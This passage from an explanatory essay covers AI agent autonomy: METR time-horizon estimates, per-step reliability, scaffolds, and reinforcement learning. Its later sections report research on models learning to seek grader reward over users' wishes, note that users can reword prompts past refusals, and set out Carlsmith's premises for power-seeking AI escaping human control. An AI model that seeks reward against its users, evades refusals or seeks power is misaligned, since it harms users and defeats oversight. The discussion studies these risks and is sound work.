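where σ is the S-shaped function from the earlier forecasting formulas. Take an invented agent with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, which would make the slope about 0.87.) A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(1.2), or 77%.

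| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives horizons for higher reliability. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly that ratio in real models. For 99% success, the invented agent's horizon would be 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

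A 50% success rate on tasks of a certain length can mean that the agent has an even chance of passing each task, or that it always passes half of them and always fails the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a pattern between these two for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which of these groups a job resembles can therefore predict the outcome much better than from the horizon alone.

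### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They extended the trend to forecast that the longest horizon would pass a month of human work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of 228 tasks. The table shows some of those estimates, along with a 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that METR's Ajeya Cotra gave in March. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra warned readers not to take the 12 hours literally.

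| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen at the bottom because the newest models passed nearly every task in the set. When a model fails only a handful of tasks, those failures determine where the curve crosses 50%. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that "the most famous chart in AI" might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

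METR replaced the chart's task set on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks and found that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers can be checked. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when they double every seven months. If the faster pace continued, the horizon would pass 167 hours in the second half of 2027, about a year before the earliest date in the original forecast.

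In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours weeks later, she called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from different tasks.

On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They do worse when the work needs judgement. In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results appear in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks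 that are hard to score, so the weakness is not a fixed limit. But the 27-hour figure covers only the checkable tasks and doesn't measure how good a model is at choosing a research direction.

A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can run unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with this horizon might finish a 27-hour task within a working day, though it fails about half the tasks of that length. A program can also run for a long time on easy work. One that keeps a company's accounts for a year may never do anything that would take a bookkeeper ten minutes. Similarly, METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair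 exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### How far to trust the numbers

Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, even if everyone succeeded. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and researchers had estimated how long the other 26 would take.

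A March analysis by a METR researcher examined the effect of such guesses and found that about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the best available value for a task's true length (METR, 2026). Times from people who did a task were only somewhat closer, with 80% within a factor of three. The longest task lengths are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if someone overestimated it. To see how much this mattered, the researcher capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. Another technique, which adds extra noise to the lengths and extrapolates back to no noise, suggested a reduction of about 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% remained possible.

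Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute, and many of those who failed would presumably have needed more time than those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

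The shape of the curve also affects the measured horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial for it. When the METR researcher counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. One slope has to fit the whole curve, so a few failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer.

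A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the set is public, and leaving those tasks out cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems that reward optimisation, which Opus 4.6 generally does well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks.

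METR's researcher concluded that most reasonable changes to the analysis lower the newest models' 50% horizons but usually keep them within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of statistical method. The January revision supports the second point, since the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones.

The rate of growth is still more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the November pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. The growth rate could also be off if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter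 than they are relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

The same proportional increase in human time may also not add the same difficulty for a model, which is another case of the earlier problem that capability has no scale with equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the tasks rather than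 the models. That wouldn't explain the rise from one hour to 12, which is entirely above that range.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary jobs

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks differ from most people's work. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The instructions are complete, a program can score the result, and the agent doesn't need to consult anyone.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested some of these differences by extending the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons in these areas also grew exponentially, but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the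 same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

If that pattern holds, messiness only delays progress. Suppose an agent's horizon on ordinary office work is an eighth of its horizon on METR's tasks. That is a gap of three doublings, or less than a year at 3.6 months per doubling. But even the messiest tasks in the study were tidy enough for a program to score, and Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

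The human times also depend on who is timed. The people timed are skilled but new to each project. On repairs that Kwa and colleagues drew from METR's own software, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If an agent completes a repair that takes a contractor eight hours, a maintainer might finish the same repair in roughly 30 to 90 minutes.

Other evaluators avoid the conversion to hours and ask whether an employer would accept the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the group behind the capabilities index. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of that index. Epoch is one small organisation with its own standards, and work that falls short of them can still be useful. But the result means that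 a model can lead on benchmarks and match skilled people at checkable coding problems without being an adequate replacement for a research employee.

### Records of agents at work

Companies that use agents can also record how often people have to step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 report on the company's own researchers, is one such record. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. That is about 25 hours of running time, but it is a poor measure of how long any one agent works alone, because a researcher may run four agents side by side for six hours each.

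Human interventions are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in the last six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30 without help, and only those would count as successes under METR's rules.

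A researcher may intervene because she has changed her mind about what she wants, not because the agent needs help. People also choose which tasks to hand over. They may keep the ones they expect an agent to fail, which would make agents look more autonomous than they are. As their trust grows, they may hand over harder tasks, which would hide improvement.

In figures OpenAI published in November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. For deciding what to delegate, the kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its length.

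In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the November data from OpenAI, and similar data from Google, with extrapolations of METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. If the extrapolated horizon were ten hours, the one inside OpenAI would be about 18 minutes.

Naam compared the companies' figures with horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not with horizons METR had measured, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. The choice of human for comparison could explain more of it. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier based its estimates on a researcher who knows the project, adjusting for that difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to roughly 2- to 7-fold, which would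 be unsurprising for messy work.

Naam also found that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This is harder to reconcile with METR's view. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or five doublings, ordinary work would follow the chart with a delay of about a year and a half at the November pace. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to settle the matter, especially since researchers may have been handing over harder work during that time. But if the gap keeps widening, METR's chart will become a steadily worse guide to what agents can do in a workplace.

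### Acting when nobody has assigned a task

Many scales of autonomy describe how much independence people choose to give a system. Examples include the levels Morris and colleagues proposed, which run from tool to agent, and a scale by Feng and colleagues that grades agents by the role left to the user, from operator to observer.

In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) instead tries to measure whether a system acts without being told to. He argues that time horizons measure only "directed" autonomy, or how much a system can do once someone has told it to act. His scale rates systems from 0 (dormant) to 5 (sets and revises its own goals) on seven dimensions, including memory over time, use of the environment and forming goals. Each system gets separate ratings for when it is working on a user's request and when it is idle.

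To reach level 4 while idle, a system has to pass what Presgraves calls the Idle-Gap Test. The tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state. Activity that depends on a schedule is rated level 2, and a response to an outside event is rated level 3.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 2.29 while working and 0.57 while idle. Manus and Hermes, two other task agents, had almost the same working scores, and anything the three did while idle was scheduled. Only Airi, a companion program, passed the test, averaging 3.71 while working and 3.86 while idle.

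These ratings are weak evidence about the particular systems. Presgraves was the only rater, and he built Airi. He discloses that he observed it for about eleven months but rated the other five systems from documents and known product behaviour. The test also depends on his debatable rule that a timer doesn't count as a trigger if it only wakes the program and the program's internal state determines what happens next. By that rule, someone could probably raise a task agent's idle score without changing the model, by waking it every hour and letting it act on its own notes.

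His distinction between directed and self-started work is sound even if the ratings are not. METR writes the instructions and the rule for success before an agent begins, and OpenAI's researchers decide what to study and which results to pursue. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what their agents write. Even Airi acts in a loop that its developer built, as the companion he chose for it to be. Passing every task METR has written would show that an agent can carry out long assignments, but not what it does without one.

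## How separate skills become autonomous action

A model may be able to read a bug report, write code and interpret test results, yet still fail to repair a program on its own. It may make an error once in every hundred steps, have no way to run the tests, or lose track of the goal partway through. Developers address these problems by making each step more reliable, building a scaffold around the model, and training it on whole tasks with rewards. Reliability and scaffolds mainly help a system pursue a goal that someone has given it. Training with rewards can also change which outcomes the system pursues, sometimes in ways its developers did not intend.

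### Reliability over many steps

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that errors on different steps are independent, and that any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing H steps is then *p*^H, the same multiplication that applied earlier to the tokens of an answer. The number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
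|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. A system can therefore become able to complete long tasks without learning any new skill. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the formula relating step accuracy to task length to argue that short tests can make progress look slow while the length of feasible tasks is growing exponentially.

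They then tested models on a task that required neither planning nor outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, its chance of an error-free run would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

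To find out why accuracy fell as the task went on, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone explained some of the decline. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more new errors the model made, an effect called "self-conditioning". Models with over 200 billion parameters were largely unaffected by length but still showed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

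Self-conditioning, in which an agent's errors make further errors more likely, matters only if the agent could have recovered from its first error. The formula assumes that one error ruins the task, so later errors make no difference. In real work, many errors can be repaired, so being able to notice them is very valuable. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and it can complete 693 steps instead of 69 with about a 50% chance of success. Self-conditioning removes much of that benefit. Repair also requires actions that the agent can undo.

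When Sinha and colleagues asked for the whole sum in a single reply, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, at most six. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude about one in 1,900, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would not detect. The researchers describe success at these sums as necessary but not sufficient for long work. Looking up and adding numbers is far simpler than an office job, in which there are many possible actions and often several good plans.

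### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied similar reasoning to METR's data, replacing steps with minutes of human working time. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every such minute, its success rate decays exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

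The constant-failure-rate model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own S-shaped curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was a quarter, which is within the margin of error. The two curves differ more at high reliability. For the previous section's hypothetical agent with a four-hour horizon, METR's curve gave a horizon of 71 seconds at 99% success, while the constant-failure-rate model gives three and a half minutes.

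Human performance did not fit a constant failure rate. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also offered a more mundane explanation, that the human curve pools people of different ability.

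Pooling different tasks has the same effect. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task without failing and a 30% chance for each hour of a hard one, and that half the tasks of every length are easy. It succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, success would fall from 60% at one hour to 36% at two hours and 13% at four. The pooled results make the agent look less likely to fail the longer it works, although its failure rate stays constant within each task.

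In 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind Ord relied on cannot show this. If such a curve falls slowly enough, a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks could have produced it whether the failure rate within each task declines, stays constant or rises. Running each task several times helps because it shows how much the tasks differ. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses corrected for those differences and found failure rates that rise during a task.

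Even that result assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments on two open reasoning models. In each experiment, doubling the number of requested steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. So *p* is not a fixed property of a model, and a developer cannot reliably calculate an agent's performance on a week-long project from its accuracy on the individual steps. It is also unclear whether an agent that has worked well for five hours deserves more or less trust in the sixth.

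### The loop around the model

However reliable a model is, it needs a scaffold before it can act. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, call the scaffold a "harness". In a typical coding agent, the loop runs as follows:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's goal, a list of available tools, stored notes and the latest results.
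2. The model replies with some reasoning and a request, for instance to run the tests.
3. The scaffold checks the request against its permissions. It then carries out the request, refuses it or asks a person.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the record, shortens the record if it has grown too long, and calls the model again.

The loop ends when the model indicates that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. Tools determine what the system can affect, memory determines how long a project it can keep track of, and permissions determine how much of the work a person still controls. A developer who removes the request for approval in step 3 makes the system more autonomous without changing the model.

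Changing only a model's memory can greatly change its score. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of losing them.

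| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The low score at low effort is odd. One possible reason is that a model with hidden reasoning loses the conclusions it reaches there, while a model without it has to write its conclusions in its notes.

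OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model produced to a sixth. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support this finding, and the foundation now publishes results for both harnesses.

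Neither scaffold contains any knowledge of the games, so the ability to solve them must have come from the model. But someone who had seen only the 62.7% result would have underestimated what the model could do in an ordinary product. OpenAI adds that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a supposedly neutral scaffold disadvantages a model that learned to rely on its memory.

Models should therefore be compared in a shared scaffold, which is fairer, but anyone who wants to know what a model could do in the world should test it in the best scaffold available. Comparing scores from different scaffolds is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played in the standard harness and Astra's score came from a different one. In the standard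 harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

A capable model can also extend its own scaffold. In a third setup, which let Astra run code, it wrote tools for each game. ARC Prize reports that for a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one that predicted the patrols, and checked the predictions against what it saw. Someone had to give the model a place to run code, and the goal was still to win the game, but nobody had to foresee that the game would need a patrol predictor.

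### What training with rewards adds

A scaffold can call a model a thousand times, but a model that has only learned to predict text may not use those calls well. Reinforcement learning trains the model on whole tasks, and a grader scores each attempt. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that current practice uses about a million training environments and that reinforcement learning now generally uses more compute than pre-training.

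Rewards strengthen behaviour whatever the reason behind it. In a well-known example, a program earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looks for a different unintended lesson, in which a model learns to aim for whatever it believes the grader rewards.

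A reward-seeking model is hard to tell from a helpful one, because graders usually reward what users want. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader prefers one style of code, and it starts to write in that style. It may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that the user prefers that style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates these explanations by making the model believe that the two preferences conflict. The researchers further trained a model on invented documents stating that the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another, then gave it ordinary tasks and recorded whose wishes it followed. Because the belief came from training and not from the prompt, the tasks did not reveal the purpose of the test.

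They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is better evidence of a learned aim than a questionnaire, because the researchers changed a belief and saw the behaviour change, much as Kenton and colleagues moved the cheese and watched the mouse. But it comes from one run of one model that is now old, and safety training might have altered the result. Wanting to please the grader on the current task also doesn't amount to having a plan that extends beyond it.

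Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical theory of the training pressures that make such traits more or less common. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

In an invented example, a model makes 10,000 training attempts, spread evenly over some number of environments. In 20% of attempts it uses a trick that works only in the current environment, and in 1% it works out what the grader rewards. Both approaches always succeed.

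| Environments | Successes that strengthen each local trick | Successes that strengthen working out the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 100 |

Training reinforces each local trick in only one environment, but it reinforces the general strategy in all of them. The general strategy gains the advantage at 20 environments, or at 200 if it starts out ten times rarer. This example ignores that a strategy becomes more frequent as training reinforces it. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a more careful toy model, reports the same kind of trade-off, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

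Like reward-seeking, reading instructions closely, checking one's work and trying to help the user succeed in many environments, so the same argument applies to them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen beneficial traits, and the improvement spread to subjects outside the training and held up under adversarial pressure. Which general strategy wins probably depends heavily on the graders. When a grader accepts work that the user would reject, a reward-seeker scores higher than a helpful model. When the grader and the user agree, both strategies earn the same reward, and the one that was more common to begin with has the advantage. The forum discussion *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* proposes marking skills training with a special tag, in the hope that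 the model will associate ruthless pursuit of reward with the tag and not with its own character.

### Whether agency arises by itself

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that autonomous agency need not arise at all. On his account, a collection of AI services could come to perform every task people want, including the development of new AI. Each service would do a bounded job with bounded resources, and no single agent with its own goals would need to direct them. For example, a translation service and a chip-design service can both be superhuman without either having long-term goals.

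Drexler's account has held up well as a claim about what is possible. Current systems do a very wide range of work in separate sessions that end when the job is done, and the task agents Presgraves examined did nothing on their own initiative when idle. The account has done worse as a description of how AI would develop. Lambert describes a method, now used for several leading models, in which a developer trains separate specialists for different domains and then trains one model to imitate them all. Developers can therefore build Drexler's specialists and still choose to merge them. The merged model is still not a unified agent, because thousands of copies can work on unrelated jobs without any shared aim. But this separation now depends on how people deploy the model, and they could remove it fairly easily.

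The writer Gwern Branwen had argued against relying on such restraint in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A "tool" here only gives answers and leaves the action to a person. Gwern expected agents to win commercially because waiting for a person is slow and expensive. He also expected them to be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its actions can also choose what to compute, which data to look at and when to stop.

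Much of this has happened. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested could carry out far longer chains of steps when they reasoned first, and Astra itself chose which programs to write for its maze. Companies' spending on training in interactive environments shows the commercial incentive. But the evidence supports a pressure on people to build autonomous systems. Today's systems did not become autonomous just because models grew, since developers wrote the scaffolds, chose the rewards and granted the permissions. Their autonomy is also mostly in carrying out assigned tasks. The best candidate for behavior that nobody intended is o3's reward-seeking, which arose from the kind of training that Gwern expected competition to encourage.

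*Simulators* (2022), published under the name Janus, sets out the simulator view, according to which a base model, one that has had only pre-training, has no goals of its own. Such a model predicts text, so it continues a story about a scheming minister with more schemes and a timetable with more departure times. On this view, the minister has goals but the model doesn't, just as the laws of physics have no goals although they govern creatures that do.

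Self-conditioning fits this view. A pure predictor given a long record of wrong sums should predict another wrong sum, and Sinha and colleagues describe the effect as a drift towards a personality that makes errors. The effect vanished in models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that this training may have shifted the models away from continuing the text and towards succeeding at the task. But the Qwen3 reasoning models also aren't given their earlier reasoning, and removing the history helped ordinary models too, so the training may not be the cause.

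A defender of the simulator view can reply that reinforcement learning only selects which character the model plays. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, agrees that training on examples of good answers works this way, making a rude character rarer without erasing him. It doubts that reinforcement learning does the same, because strong training pressure can make a model's written reasoning less readable to people, and no character in human text reasons like that. Pure base models may also be disappearing. Lambert notes that developers now add reasoning examples before reinforcement learning starts, and that it is unclear whether any base model without them still exists.

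The two accounts make different predictions about o3. If the reward-seeker is one character among many, a prompt that evokes a different character should largely remove it. If training has built reward-seeking into the way the network solves problems, it should persist whatever character the prompt describes. Repeating the contrastive test under many prompts would help distinguish between the accounts.

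## What the distinction changes in assessing catastrophic risk

It matters little to someone who wants a model's help in making a pathogen whether reward-seeking belongs to a network or to a character it plays. That person already has a harmful goal and can supply the plan, the laboratory and the patience. They lack expertise, which a model with one narrow ability might provide. A model that escaped human control would have to supply most of these things itself.

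The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked out what it would need in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they are strategically aware, meaning that their plans rest on a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain from power over people. He then gives six premises about what will happen by 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

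1. People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
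6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are one person's guesses, but the list of premises helps to show what a newly emerged ability changes. A jump in capability most directly affects the first premise, but setting that premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the product only from 5.1% to 7.9%. A more capable system might also be harder to stop, which would raise the probability of the fifth premise. Evidence about the goals models acquire in training is relevant to the third and fourth.

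| | A person misuses a model for cyber or biological harm | People lose control of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | One dangerous skill that the person lacks | Many skills, enough to gain power and keep it |
| Planning | The person can do it | The model does it, over a long period |
| Strategic awareness | Not needed | Needed |
| Autonomy | Helpful | Needed |
| Opportunity | Access to the model, plus materials or targets | Access to computers, money or people, and weak oversight |
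| Harmful propensity | The person's | The model's |

The left-hand column depends somewhat on the model's tendencies, because most commercial models refuse to help with weapons. But a determined user can look for a wording that gets past the refusal, and anyone who can download a model's parameters can train the refusals away. Autonomy also increases what one person can do. With reliable agents, a hacker can attack thousands of targets at once, instead of the few they could manage if they had to approve every step.

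Most assessments of loss of control now separate these conditions. In February 2026, an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would let them escape control. The best time horizon METR had published was then about five hours. By November it was 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, so the panel's judgement about ability needs revisiting sooner than its account of the conditions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked for means, motive and opportunity in AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

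### Jumps between tests

Developers test for dangerous abilities at intervals, so a model can acquire one between tests. They guard against this with a safety margin, treating a model as dangerous somewhat before it becomes dangerous.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it has used since 2023 to manage catastrophic risks, called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" so that a test would give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area around that buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Snell and colleagues later used fine-tuned models to forecast at most 4.3 times ahead in compute, which suggests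 that no one could reliably forecast across a sixfold margin.

Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six after one round finished three days late, arguing that hurried testers do a worse job of drawing out what a model can do. This is reasonable, but a longer interval is riskier when progress is fast. In six months, time horizons grow 1.8-fold if they double every seven months, and 3.2-fold if they double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November.

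Whether a safety margin works also depends on how sharply scores rise from one model to the next. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it completes some task 80% of the time, and the developer sets the alarm at 30%. If successive models score 10, 40 and 85%, the second one triggers the alarm. If they score 1, 2 and 85%, the first model to trigger it is already dangerous. Partial credit, repeated attempts or easier versions of the task may reveal the rise earlier, if the testers know which components of the task to look for.

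Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among the limitations of its case that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". Research on emergence is more useful for assessing sudden changes in capabilities than in propensities, because most of it measured capabilities. A developer who sees test scores rise smoothly has learned little about whether the model's aims will stay the same.

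### The sharp left turn

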